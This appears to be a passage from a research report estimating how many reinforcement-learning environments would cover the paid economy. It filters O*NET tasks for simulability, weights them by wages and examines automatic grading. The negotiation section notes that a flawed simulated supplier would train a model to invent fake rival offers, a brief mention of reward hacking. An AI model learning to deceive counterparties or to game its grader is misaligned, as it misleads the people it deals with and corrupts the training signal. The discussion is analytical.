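The emerging tasks for office and administrative occupations allow a small check of whether work missing from one occupation is listed under another. Release 30.2 has ten of them, all new rather than revised. Three are physical: digging around utility meters, installing meters and stocking a post office lobby. The other seven are hiring library staff, updating contact databases, tracking employees' time, checking facts online, designing page layouts, presenting statistical results and writing statistical code. Each of these seven has an obvious counterpart in another occupation.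 For example, tracking employees' time was missing for executive secretaries, but payroll clerks have several statements about it and no emerging tasks of their own.

Ten entries are too few to give a reliable rate, and there are counterexamples. The same release lists loading digital films into servers and projectors as a new task for projectionists, which probably needs its own software. Because the surveys are slow, they are also more likely to miss unfamiliar work than familiar work. Two tasks that sound alike may differ too much for practice on one to help with the other, and only training experiments can establish whether it does.

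Even so, the missing statements have a limited effect on the number of environments. If they add a share g to the inventory and a fraction s of them needs new settings, the number of environments grows by about g × s. This assumes that each new environment covers as many statements as an old one, and that the added statements are as easy to simulate and grade. With the high figure of 29% for g and a guess of one fifth for s, the increase is about 6%. If every missing statement needed a new setting, the increase would be 29%, which is still small compared with a possible tenfold error in k.

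O*NET also leaves out unpaid work. Caring for one's own children and keeping a family's accounts don't belong to any listed occupation, although nannies and bookkeepers do similar things for pay. Informal paid work, such as cash jobs, often matches a listed occupation too, but official pay figures may miss it. The estimate covers only the paid economy, so it excludes unpaid work. The main value of N remains 18,838, and 24,300 is the high case.

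## Setting aside work that software cannot simulate

O*NET's 18,838 task statements include the duties of dishwashers, floor layers and tree fallers. An environment made of programs and files can't simulate most of this work, so the estimate should exclude it. Researchers usually find the share of statements that remains by showing a language model each statement and asking whether the work is physical or digital. Their results range from 11% to 56%, mainly because they asked different questions.

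### What the researchers asked

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used the most permissive rule, which they call a physical feasibility gate. They told the model to fail a task only if it "irreducibly requires physical embodiment", and to pass it if a worker could do it primarily through digital means. Of the 17,893 task statements with usable scores, 10,045 passed and the other 43.9% failed. Failed statements score zero in their index because they are interested only in software environments.

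That wording still includes a lot of work that is neither physical nor digital in the ordinary sense. A counsellor and client, for example, don't strictly need to be in the same room, because they could talk by video call.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrower category of work that involves using a computer. They count 5,806 such task descriptions in 743 occupations, about 31% of the 18,796 statements O*NET had at the time. They also asked a model whether each task primarily requires digital or physical work, and combined the answers into a digital share for each broad field. The share was 88% for management, 71% for architecture and engineering, and 70% for legal work. The management figure looks high, given how much time managers spend in meetings. The model had only two labels to choose from, and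 meetings are not manual labour, so "digital" here may often just mean "not physical".

The strictest filter comes from Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. It keeps 2,131 of 18,796 statements, in 287 occupations. A statement had to meet four conditions:

- The model, GPT-4o, answered yes when asked whether the occupation mainly involves using computers.
- It also answered yes when asked whether a worker could finish the task on a computer.
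- O*NET had classified the statement as core or supplemental.
- Workers performed the task more than monthly.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 2,131 statements because it reused this filter, so its figure does not independently support the filter.

The question about the task itself is fairly lenient, since it requires only that the task can be finished on a computer. The other conditions explain much of the reduction. Only 287 of O*NET's 923 occupations (31%) have any statements left. At the average of about 20 statements each, those occupations would have started with roughly 5,800, so nearly two thirds of their statements were removed too. Judging the occupation first discards all the computer work in a mostly manual job, such as a mechanic's orders for parts. The frequency condition discards quarterly and annual duties. Both conditions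 suited a study that surveyed workers about their regular computer tasks, but someone building training environments can simulate an annual tax form as easily as a weekly time sheet.

| Filter | What the model had to decide | Statements kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Whether the task irreducibly requires a body | 10,045 of 17,893 | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Whether the work is primarily digital or physical | 5,806 of about 18,800 | 31% |
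| Shao and colleagues | Whether the job mainly involves computers, and whether a computer is enough for the task | 2,131 of 18,796 | 11% |

The choice of model seems to matter much less than the choice of question. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ran their gate with three models from different developers. Any two models agreed on 93.6% to 95.3% of statements, and the share scoring zero stayed between 42.8% and 43.9%. An earlier version of the index, with an older model, had 40.7% at zero. The comparison with other groups is imperfect because they used different models as well as different questions. Agreement between models doesn't prove that their scores are correct, since they may make the same errors about a job.

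GPT-4o's labels in OpenAI's test of professional work suggest that language models sometimes misjudge jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label every task as digital or not, weighted the tasks by frequency, importance and relevance, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were. Registered nurses and supervisors of production workers both qualified, but it is hard to believe that three fifths of nursing happens on a computer. Even if the labels were right, a threshold for whole occupations would include their physical duties along with their digital ones, so the estimate filters individual statements instead.

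### Shares of tasks, jobs and pay

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, economists faced a similar problem when they wanted to know how much work could continue during lockdowns. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified whole occupations using O*NET's survey answers about working conditions. Signs that a job could not be done at home included working outdoors every day, hardly ever using email, and dealing with violent people at least once a week. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely at home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) still uses their measure as a proxy for how well an occupation suits remote work.

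A newer measure, from Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, starts from tasks. Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, had GPT-4o label every O*NET task by whether a person could do it remotely, and it labelled about 34% of them remote. But only 18% of occupations had all of their three most important tasks labelled remote, and only 13% had all of their top five labelled remote. If remote tasks were spread randomly across occupations, about 0.5% of occupations (0.34⁵) would have all five, so remote tasks are heavily concentrated in certain occupations.

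Barnett found the gap between his 13% and Dingel and Neiman's earlier 37% surprising. He suggests that the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job remotely, as when doctors saw patients by video. Some of the gap may also come from how they counted. Dingel and Neiman counted jobs, which gives larger occupations more weight, whereas Barnett's 13% counts every occupation once.

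Together, the two studies put the remote share at 34% of task statements, 37% of employment and 46% of wages. The 34% comes from a different classification, so only the other two figures isolate the effect of weighting. They imply that jobs people can do at home pay about 45% more on average than the rest (46 ÷ 37, divided by 54 ÷ 63). Weighting by pay can also magnify a single misclassification. Patwardhan and colleagues put the total pay of registered nurses at $323 billion, about 11% of the pay of all 44 occupations in their test, while a typical occupation's 20 statements are about 0.1% of O*NET's list. Wrongly classing nursing as digital would therefore change a share of pay much more than a share of statements. This step needs the share of statements, because N counts statements.

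The pandemic research also supports filtering by task statement. For *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), researchers judged which of O*NET's intermediate work activities people could do from home. The most contentious point was that the answer for some activities depended on the industry. A task statement belongs to one occupation, which removes some of this ambiguity.

### Computer work that is hard to simulate

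All these filters test whether a person could do the work at a screen, or at least without using their body. A training environment also needs software that responds to the model's actions roughly as the real setting would. Much of the setting in a payroll office is already software, so a copy can behave almost identically, but other computer work depends on things outside the computer.

A purchasing agent who negotiates with a supplier by email does entirely digital work, but the result depends on the supplier, who has private costs, may remember last year's dispute, and can walk away. A builder could have a second language model play the supplier and give it a secret minimum price, but the model in training would then learn what works on that simulated supplier. If the simulated supplier tends to give in when the buyer invents a rival offer, training will reward inventing rival offers,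 even though a real supplier may check whether the offer exists.

Large trades in financial markets are also hard to simulate. Recorded prices are good enough for practising small trades, which wouldn't have moved the market. A large order would have changed the price, and the record doesn't include how other traders would have responded. The builder has to model those traders, and a trading strategy may succeed in the environment only by exploiting flaws in that model. Advertising is similar, because a campaign can be written on a computer but its success depends on what customers do.

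Simulated people are still useful when their reactions are only a step towards the result. For example, when a payroll clerk asks a supervisor about overtime, the simulated supervisor mainly has to give the right fact. A simulation is much less reliable when the other person's reaction is itself the result, as in negotiation or persuasion.

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires proprietary software, personal data or communication between people from the first version of their test. Ordinary payroll work involves all three. Someone building a training environment can imitate the software and invent the employee records, but has no equally good substitute for how people behave.

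Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index includes a rough measure of this difficulty. One of its eight ratings covers how faithfully and cheaply software could reproduce a task's setting. A score of 1 is for work that "requires live markets, real humans with genuine stakes", and 10 is for natively digital work that costs almost nothing to copy. Statements that passed the gate average 5.6, and at least a quarter score 4 or lower. Removing that quarter would leave about 7,500 statements, or 42% of those scored.

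The cutoff at 4 is arbitrary, and the ratings come from a language model told to consider methods that might plausibly exist within five years. Still, the ratings show that the gap between digital and simulable work could be large. For example, management has a digital share of 88%, yet Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list chief executives among the occupations whose settings are hard to simulate.

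### Control rooms and robots

Some work that sounds physical is easy to simulate. A gas plant is full of heavy equipment, but an operator in its control room sees readings on a screen and sends commands. A program that models pressures and flows can produce the readings and respond to the commands. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink find the same pattern among air traffic controllers, nuclear reactor operators and power dispatchers. Their index ranks these occupations above the median because the workers choose from a limited set of actions and get immediate feedback from instruments. An earlier index of exposure to language models gives the same occupations low scores, since little of their work is text.

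A question about computers doesn't necessarily exclude control-room work. Power distributors and dispatchers pass even the filter that Shao and colleagues used. Duties such as repairing a pump by hand would still be excluded, so usually only part of a control-room occupation passes. The effect on the total is also small, because all the occupations that score low on the earlier index and high on the new one, including several kinds of counsellor, make up 3.3% of 93.7 million US positions.

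Including simulated robotics would make a much larger difference. A model could in principle practise loading a dishwasher in a physics simulator, which is also software. If every statement that failed the gate became simulable, and each environment served as many statements as before, the number of environments would rise by about 78%. But a builder would have to reproduce weight, friction and soft materials for a particular robot body, and the skill would then have to work on a real machine. Existing tests cover much less than whole jobs. Wang and colleagues surveyed robotics benchmarks for their 2026 study and found that many concentrate on single movements such as grasping and pushing, and that the written instructions are often as simple as "pick up trash". They included only two robotics benchmarks in the study. The estimate leaves robotics out, so it applies only to software environments.

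### The payroll list and the range to use

Of the 21 statements for payroll clerks, only "Distribute and collect timecards each pay period" is likely to fail the physical gate, and that may be due to old wording. In an office with time-recording software, employees can enter their own hours and nobody hands out cards, but a model given only O*NET's sentence cannot determine whether the office uses such software.

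A stricter test would also remove the three statements that plainly consist of dealing with people, because success in them depends largely on how other people react. That leaves 17 to 20 statements, or 81% to 95%. The frequency condition from Shao and colleagues might also remove payroll tax returns, although the simulated office already has the records and programs needed to prepare them.

For the whole inventory, the estimate uses a range of 31% to 56%, with 42% as a middle value.

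| Case | Basis | Share | Statements out of 18,838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Work that involves using a computer | 31% | about 5,800 |
| Middle | Work that passes the gate, minus the hardest quarter to simulate | 42% | about 7,900 |
| High | All work that passes the gate | 56% | about 10,600 |

The range excludes the 11% figure because that figure depends partly on how often workers do a task and what the rest of their job is like, neither of which affects whether software can simulate the task. The true share could be below the low case, since some computer work is also hard to simulate. Removing a quarter of the computer work would lower the share to 23%, but that deduction is probably too large, because work that needs a computer is likely easier to simulate than the average statement that passes the gate. All three shares are upper limits on p, the term in the formula for usable work,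 because a grader must also be able to score the result.

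## Weighting tasks by the wages paid for them

So far, each task statement has counted once, regardless of how many people do the work or how much they earn. A developer who cannot cover everything would rather start with the work employers spend the most on. Ranking units of work by wage bill, or total pay, shows how many environments would cover half of all pay, or 80%, or 95%.

### From a list of statements to a curve

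The wage bill of one task statement is

**W = L × w × s**

Here L is the number of workers in the occupation, w is their mean annual pay, and s is the statement's share of the job. The shares within an occupation add up to 1, so the wage bills of its statements add up to its total pay.

To draw the curve, an analyst calculates W for every statement and adds up the results within each cluster, a group of statements that one environment could serve. The analyst then sorts the clusters from largest to smallest and keeps a running total. For K clusters, the share of pay that the first n environments cover is

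**C(n) = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)**

Each statement must belong to only one cluster, or its wages will count twice.

*Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey report from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the average US wage at $69,770 in May 2025. It also reports that 6.4 million construction and extraction workers made up 4.1% of employment, which implies about 156 million jobs and a national wage bill of roughly $10.9 trillion. This total is well below the $18 trillion that Mechanize's founders used, partly because the survey leaves out benefits and self-employed people.

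The survey covers about 830 occupations and O*NET has data on 923, so some O*NET occupations share an official employment figure. The analyst has to divide the workers among those occupations, because giving each one the full number would count the same people more than once.

WageDex, a website that republishes the survey, lists 153,140 payroll clerks in May 2025. Their median pay is $58,260, according to the table in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-3051.00*, although the sentence above the table describes this as what they earn "on average". The formula needs the mean, because total pay is the mean multiplied by the number of workers. A tenth of the clerks earn $39,500 or less and a tenth earn $81,350 or more. Interpolating between the published percentiles, with a guess for pay in the bottom and top tenths, gives a mean of about $60,000.

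The occupation's wage bill is therefore about $9.2 billion, or 0.08% of the national total. If each of the 21 task statements takes an equal share of the job, each is worth about $438 million a year. The average across all 18,838 statements is about $580 million.

### Splitting one salary among 21 duties

The weak point of the formula is s, because O*NET doesn't rate how many hours a task takes. Any division of a salary among tasks therefore rests on an assumption. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink face the same problem when they combine task scores into an occupation score. They divide each task's importance rating by the sum of the importance ratings in its occupation.

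For payroll clerks, weighting tasks by importance is hardly different from weighting them equally. Singulariki's *Process and issue employee paychecks and statements of earnings and deductions* shows importance ratings for 14 of the occupation's leading task statements, all between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. The most important of these tasks would therefore be assigned only about 9% more in wages than the least important. Distributing and collecting timecards is rated 4.6, almost the same as computing wages, though it surely takes much less of a clerk's time.

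Frequency separates tasks more sharply, but the categories are broad. In a 2022 O*NET release, the five leading payroll tasks were all labeled "more than monthly". The next category up is "more than weekly", so the label covers anything from just over 12 to about 52 times a year. Frequency also doesn't measure how long a task takes each time.

The table divides $100 of pay among three payroll duties in four ways. In this example, the company pays its staff every two weeks and files tax returns every quarter. The hours are invented: 12 for each round of wage computation, two for each round of timecards, and ten for each tax return.

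| Weighting | Compute wages | Distribute and collect timecards | File payroll tax returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Importance | $34 | $33 | $34 |
| Frequency | $46 | $46 | $7 |
| Hours | $77 | $13 | $10 |

(Amounts are rounded.)

Tax returns tie for first by importance but come last by frequency, and timecards do the reverse. Neither rating approximates how working hours are split among the duties. An analyst could multiply frequency by an estimate of how long each duty takes, but that estimate would have to come from outside O*NET.

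An employer pays one salary for tasks of very different value. Even with accurate hours, the formula would therefore give every task in a job the same hourly rate. Auriel, a practitioner who writes about training data, argues in *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality* that builders should consult official labour statistics and then aim for the "$200/hour part" of a marketing job rather than the $15 part.

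Past automation suggests that the difference matters. Damian Saccocio and Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, write that taxi drivers' wages fell when cheap satellite navigation reduced the expertise they needed. Proofreaders' wages rose when software took over routine checking, because the remaining work demanded more expertise. Knowing the streets evidently accounted for a larger share of a driver's pay than of the working day.

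How a job's wages are split among its tasks matters less once the task statements are grouped into clusters. If one simulated office serves all three duties in the table, their combined wage bill depends only on their total share of the job. The split matters more when a job's duties belong to several clusters, as a library assistant's do. Clustering also reduces the effect of how finely O*NET divides the work. O*NET has three similar statements about payroll clerks' time records, and a single combined statement would rank much higher. Adding up the wages in the cluster makes up most of that difference.

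### How concentrated pay is

Total wages vary widely across occupations, but no single occupation receives a large share. The average among 830 occupations is 0.12% of the national wage bill, or about $13 billion. Registered nurses receive $323 billion according to OpenAI's test of professional work, which is about 3% of the national wage bill and some 35 times as much as payroll clerks receive. The 44 occupations in that test are about 5% of all occupations and receive about $2.9 trillion, roughly a quarter of all pay. OpenAI did not simply pick the 44 occupations with the highest total wages, so the top 44 must receive at least that share.

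Employment is also spread unevenly across the occupations within a broad field. Construction labourers and the supervisors of construction and extraction workers make up about 30% of their field's 6.4 million workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated total wages in 23 broad fields by multiplying each occupation's employment by its median salary and adding up the results. They identify management as the most important valuable, heavily digital field that AI benchmarks neglect. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped, and legal work for 0.3%. Most examples belong to computer and mathematical occupations, which by their count make up 7.6% of employment. If training environments follow the same pattern as benchmarks, builders are not prioritizing fields in order of total wages.

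The same study also distributes employment and pay over O*NET's 41 generalized activities, using importance ratings as weights. No skill category dominates. "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" together account for less than 5% of employment, though an even split among the 41 activities would give any two of them 4.9%. Importance ratings vary little, so using them as weights tends to push results towards an even split. The even distribution may therefore reflect the choice of weights as much as the work people do. Wang and colleagues warn that the figures approximate each skill's relative importance and do not count the people using it.

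Public tables also allow a rough calculation for the 2,087 detailed activities, whose average wage bill is about $5.2 billion. The analyst divides each statement's pay equally among the activities linked to it, then adds up the pay for each activity. "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers" is linked to two activities, so each would receive $219 million of payroll clerks' pay. The average across all 24,087 links is about $450 million. At that average, "Calculate financial data", with 17 statements, would have a wage bill of $7.7 billion, and "Enter information into databases or software programs", with 33, would have one of about $15 billion, only 0.14% of the national total. A proper calculation would use each occupation's pay and employment, and could spread pay much less evenly across activities.

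High pay does not seem to make work harder to turn into environments. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink sorted 94.5 million US positions into deciles by salary and scored them on a 100-point feasibility index. The average score was 34.2 in the lowest-paid decile, peaked at 42.7 in the eighth, and was 39.0 in the highest. When they compared occupations and adjusted for seniority, they found no clear relationship between salary and feasibility.

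### A worked example of the long tail

The number of environments depends heavily on the long tail. Suppose there are 2,000 clusters and that each one's share of pay is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second cluster then has half the pay of the largest, and the hundredth has a hundredth of it. To turn these values into shares, divide each by their sum:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,000 ≈ 8.18

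The largest cluster accounts for 1 ÷ 8.18, or about 12%, of pay. The 33 largest cover half, about 390 cover 80%, and about 1,330 cover 95%. Going from 80% to 95% takes another 940 environments, more than twice as many as the first 80% took.

The result is sensitive to the shape of the curve. A more general rule makes each cluster's share of pay proportional to 1/rankᵃ, and raising the exponent concentrates more pay in the top clusters.

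| Exponent a | Largest cluster's share | Clusters for 80% | Clusters for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equal) | 0.05% | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 1,290 | 1,810 |
| 0.75 | 4.3% | 930 | 1,670 |
| 1 | 12% | 390 | 1,330 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 67 | 630 |

Raising the exponent from 0.75 to 1.25 cuts the number of environments needed for 80% coverage by a factor of about 14, but cuts the number needed for 95% by a factor of less than three. Whether an 80% target requires few or many environments therefore depends mostly on an assumption about the largest clusters.

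The size of the largest cluster is a rough check on the 1/rank rule. If simulable work accounts for 46% of wages, the share that Dingel and Neiman found for jobs people can do at home, its wages total about $5 trillion a year. Under the 1/rank rule, the largest cluster would then have a wage bill of about $610 billion, nearly twice the pay of all registered nurses. That seems too much for one environment, even one that serves many occupations. With an exponent of 0.75, the wage bill would be $215 billion, which is easier to believe. The true curve is probably flatter than 1/rank near the top, so 80% coverage would probably take more than 390 of the 2,000 clusters.

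### Why 80% of tasks is not 80% of jobs

Tasks within a job are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others also get done. For example, computing wages perfectly is of little use if the payroll department never issues the payments. A developer looking at such a curve might stop at 80% because each further environment adds so little pay, but this would overlook how much the remaining tasks add to the value of those already covered.

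If the environments covered a random 80% of all task statements, the chance that they covered all 21 of a payroll clerk's duties would be 0.8²¹, or just under 1%. If they instead covered some occupations completely and ignored the rest, up to 80% of jobs could be fully covered. The real figure would fall in between, because similar duties cluster in the same occupations.

Economists often describe this dependence with Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one badly done step lowers the value of the whole product. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, published by EIG, applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others, so the remaining human work can become better and more valuable. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the argument to the whole economy, where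 weak links limit how much growth automation can produce.

The case for stopping early is weaker if a job needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and a covered task no longer takes any human time. In that case, if environments cover a share c of the working hours, one person can produce at most 1 ÷ (1 − c) times as much as before, which is five times as much at 80% coverage and 20 times as much at 95%. Under the 1/rank rule, going from 80% to 95% takes 3.4 times as many environments but quadruples this maximum, so potential output per worker does not show the steeply diminishing returns that wages covered show over that range.

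Firms may also pay more for AI that covers a whole job. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that adopting AI is costly for an existing organization, so a firm is more likely to invest if it can automate a whole job instead of one task. If so, a developer should sometimes build a small environment before a larger one because the small one completes the coverage of an occupation.

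Partial coverage can still reduce the number of jobs. If environments covered every payroll duty except the three that consist of dealing with people, they would cover 86% of the pay under equal weights, or about $7.9 billion. An employer with four clerks could then give the remaining duties to one of them, but an employer with one clerk would still need somebody, perhaps for fewer hours.

Cost is also a reason to stop improving a model before it performs every task perfectly. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models firms that choose between human work, partial automation and full automation. The cost of improving a system rises ever more steeply with its accuracy. For many tasks, the next improvement eventually costs more than the labour it saves, so it makes sense for a firm to leave some of the work to people.

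Covering a task is different from automating it. Saccocio and Thompson report that experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and found the best models' work usable without changes about two thirds of the time. People would still have to find and correct the rest.

### Fixed costs and the size of the market

A task can be unprofitable to automate even when a machine does it well, because the system costs too much to build. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) gives the example of a small bakery that might use a camera and a vision system to spot spoiled ingredients. The study models the performance a task requires, the cost of building a system that achieves it, and whether a firm would adopt that system. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

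The rule behind this result is short. Automation pays when

**hours replaced > fixed cost ÷ (hourly wage − hourly running cost of the machine)**

If fitting an AI system to a company's payroll costs $50,000 and saves $25 for every hour of human work it replaces, the company recovers its money after 2,000 hours. A payroll bureau with 100 full-time clerks would replace that many hours in two and a half working days, while a small business that spends two hours a week on payroll would take 19 years.

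Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, build this kind of fixed cost into a general economic model and apply it to computer vision. They estimate the cost of training from an experiment in which they fine-tuned existing vision models, training them further for particular tasks. They find that scale accounts for about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people. Their March 2026 draft, *AI and Scale*, put this at roughly three quarters, so the exact share depends on modelling choices. Both versions project that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will use the technology by 2035, so large firms adopt it first.

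These figures describe vision systems that firms adapt for themselves. As Lashkari explains in MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment* (2026), training has a substantial cost "that doesn't rise with scale of production". An AI developer also pays a fixed cost when it buys an environment, but can spread it over every customer who uses the resulting model. Saccocio and Thompson accept that general-purpose language models lower the barrier for this reason.

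Payroll shows how much this pooling matters. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the industry that employed the most payroll clerks in 2023 was accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services, where the 17,780 clerks were only 1.62% of workers. Few employers could justify a payroll environment of their own, but a developer selling to all of them would spread the cost over a $9.2 billion wage bill.

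The same reasoning applies to the smallest clusters. If $5 trillion of pay is divided among 2,000 clusters, the smallest has about $306 million a year under the 1/rank rule, and about $94 million even in the steepest row of the table. At the prices in the first section, an elaborate environment with 200 training tasks costs about $500,000, and the computation to train on them costs about the same. The developer would need to recover roughly $1 million, which is at most about 1% of one year's pay for the smallest cluster. Building costs alone therefore give a developer little reason to stop at 80%, provided that one environment serves every employer. If each of 300 firms needed its own version, the total cost for the smallest cluster would roughly equal its annual pay under the 1/rank rule.

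## Sorting tasks by whether results can be graded automatically

RL needs a score for every attempt a model makes, so a task that software can simulate is useless for training if nothing can grade it. The payroll office in the first section had 300 training tasks, which at 64 attempts each makes 19,200 attempts to grade. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to compare AI output with human output, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At that speed, one person working full time would need about nine years to grade the payroll attempts. RL therefore depends on automatic graders, and the share of work they can grade determines how far p falls below the 31% to 56% of statements that software might simulate.

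### From exact checks to delayed outcomes

The most dependable graders run a test that the result either passes or fails. In Barber and Denain's example, a model edits a software project's code to fix a bug, and the grader then runs the project's own tests. A payroll grader could check that each employee's net pay and deductions add up to gross pay. Such checks are consistent and take few resources to run, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a coding task pass the tests, although some are better engineered than others.

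A grader can also compare the result with the builder's reference answer. This works for a table of revenue by region, or for the $980 that the underpaid employee in the payroll office should have received. It works less well when several answers are acceptable, because the grader may reject a correct report that groups the same totals differently.

Reports, plans and letters usually need a rubric. For a reply to an employee unhappy about a deduction, the criteria might be that the reply names the right deduction, gives the right amount and explains how to dispute it. The score depends on how well the expert chose the criteria and how well the grading model applies them.

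The results of some work aren't known for months. A personnel manager who redesigns a pay scheme to reduce resignations has to wait to see who resigns. An environment builder can use old records to grade predictions of resignations, but if the task is to design the scheme, those records only show the outcomes of schemes that companies tried. The builder could grade schemes with a rubric instead, but the model would then learn to write schemes that experts approve of, which may not be the ones that keep employees.

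Developers may still be able to train a model on work that lacks a reliable grader by having it imitate good examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered this more practical than RL when good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. The estimate leaves such work out because it counts only RL environments.

### How the RL Feasibility Index scores a task

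Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, the source of the physical gate, rates O\*NET task statements on questions like these. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash in the main version, reads one statement at a time, along with its occupation's title. If the statement passes the gate, the model gives it eight scores from 1 to 10, with higher scores for work better suited to RL. The model is instructed to justify each score before choosing it.

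The table describes the two ends of each scale. The averages come from an earlier version of the index, which used an older model, and cover only statements that passed the gate. The payroll scores are invented and apply to the O*NET statement "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers".

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 10 | Average | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Only rare experts can judge, and they disagree | A program can check the result with certainty | 4.5 | 9 |
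| Environment simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and almost free to copy | 5.4 | 9 |
| State observability | Vital information is unwritten or physical | All information is in structured digital form | 5.5 | 8 |
| Task variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 3.7 | 6 |
| Sequential decision depth | Dozens of decisions, each depending on the last | One step | 4.4 | 7 |
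| Feedback density | One late, overall judgement | Immediate feedback on every step | 4.6 | 8 |
| Tool accessibility | Complicated commercial screens with no way to script them | Plain text, code or a direct software connection | 6.1 | 6 |
| Output tangibility | Nothing to inspect afterwards | A finished product that anyone can inspect | 6.4 | 9 |

The index converts the average of the eight scores to a scale from 0 to 100:

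**index = (mean score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100**

The payroll scores add up to 62, so their mean is 7.75 and the index is 75. A statement that fails the gate gets 0. An occupation's score is the average of its statements' scores, weighted by importance.

Payroll clerks score 75.2. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1, and construction occupations average 7.6. Most of that gap comes from the physical gate. Statements that pass the gate average 52.0 across the whole economy, so computer and mathematical occupations are only slightly above the average for work that isn't physical.

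Task variability and verification method have the lowest average scores in the current version. In the earlier version, decision depth scored slightly below verification. Variability scores are low partly because a task statement describes a whole category of work. For example, "Prepare reports" covers every report a person writes in that job. The scale also counts the breadth of knowledge required. A low variability score mainly means that the builder must write more training tasks. It is a weak argument against building an environment, since developers want to train on varied cases.

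A low verification score is more serious. Output tangibility has the highest average, so most of this work leaves a document or file that a grader could open, but people may still disagree about whether it is any good. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use report writing to show why the occupation matters. A statistical assistant's report consists of tables of numbers, which a program can check. A chief sustainability officer's report weighs qualitative evidence and the views of different groups, and two experts could reasonably grade it differently. Ordinary software has probably also taken over much of the work that is easiest to check, so more of the work left to people is hard to check.

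The combined index is a poor test of whether a task can be graded, because high scores on other dimensions can make up for a low verification score. A task that scored 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would have an index of 87.5, well above payroll, even though no grader could score it reliably. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave the dimensions equal weight because they saw no reason to favor any of them. They also noted that a task needs both verification and simulation, which is a better argument for requiring a minimum score on each than for averaging them. They did not set a cut-off for the index or the verification score.

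### Comparison with earlier exposure scores

The new index would add little if older measures of AI exposure ranked tasks the same way. The most widely used measures come from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2024 labelled each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Their alpha score counts only tasks where the model can do this alone. Beta also counts tasks that need extra software, at half weight, and gamma counts them at full weight. The table shows how these scores correlate with the feasibility index across occupations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

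| Earlier score | All task statements | Only statements that pass the physical gate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, labelled by GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Beta, labelled by GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Gamma, labelled by GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Beta, labelled by people | 0.85 | −0.10 |

The measures therefore agree mostly on which work is physical. When that work is excluded, gamma and the human-labelled beta have little or no relationship with feasibility for RL, and the correlation with GPT-4's beta falls by more than half. Only the correlation with alpha stays about the same. The near-zero figure for gamma exaggerates the disagreement, because 294 of the 847 remaining occupations have the maximum gamma score, so gamma can't rank them against each other. Some of the remaining occupations are also manual jobs represented by only one or two administrative duties, which makes their averages erratic.

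The two beta rows use the same definition, but the feasibility index has a modest positive correlation with GPT-4's labels and a slightly negative one with people's. For example, people gave medical transcriptionists a beta of 0.23, while GPT-4 gave them 0.87. The index's correlation with GPT-4's beta may therefore partly reflect opinions that language models share.

### How far to trust the labels

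Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Scores from any two of the three models had a correlation of at least 0.965 across occupations, so the rankings of occupations hardly depend on the model. Across task statements, the correlations were 0.868 to 0.898.

These correlations are high partly because so many statements fail the gate and score zero. Whether a statement passes the gate accounts for about 80% of the variance in Gemini's scores. Two models that agreed perfectly on the gate but gave unrelated scores to the statements that passed would still have a correlation of about 0.8. The actual correlations are higher, so the models agree on more than the gate, but the published comparison covers the gate and the combined index and does not measure agreement on verification alone.

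Some models also give higher scores than others. Statements that pass the gate average about 52 with Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna, but 59.6 with GLM-5.3. This difference hardly affects a ranking, but it greatly affects how many statements pass a cut-off. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off of 52 would keep half of these statements with Gemini and about two thirds with GLM-5.3.

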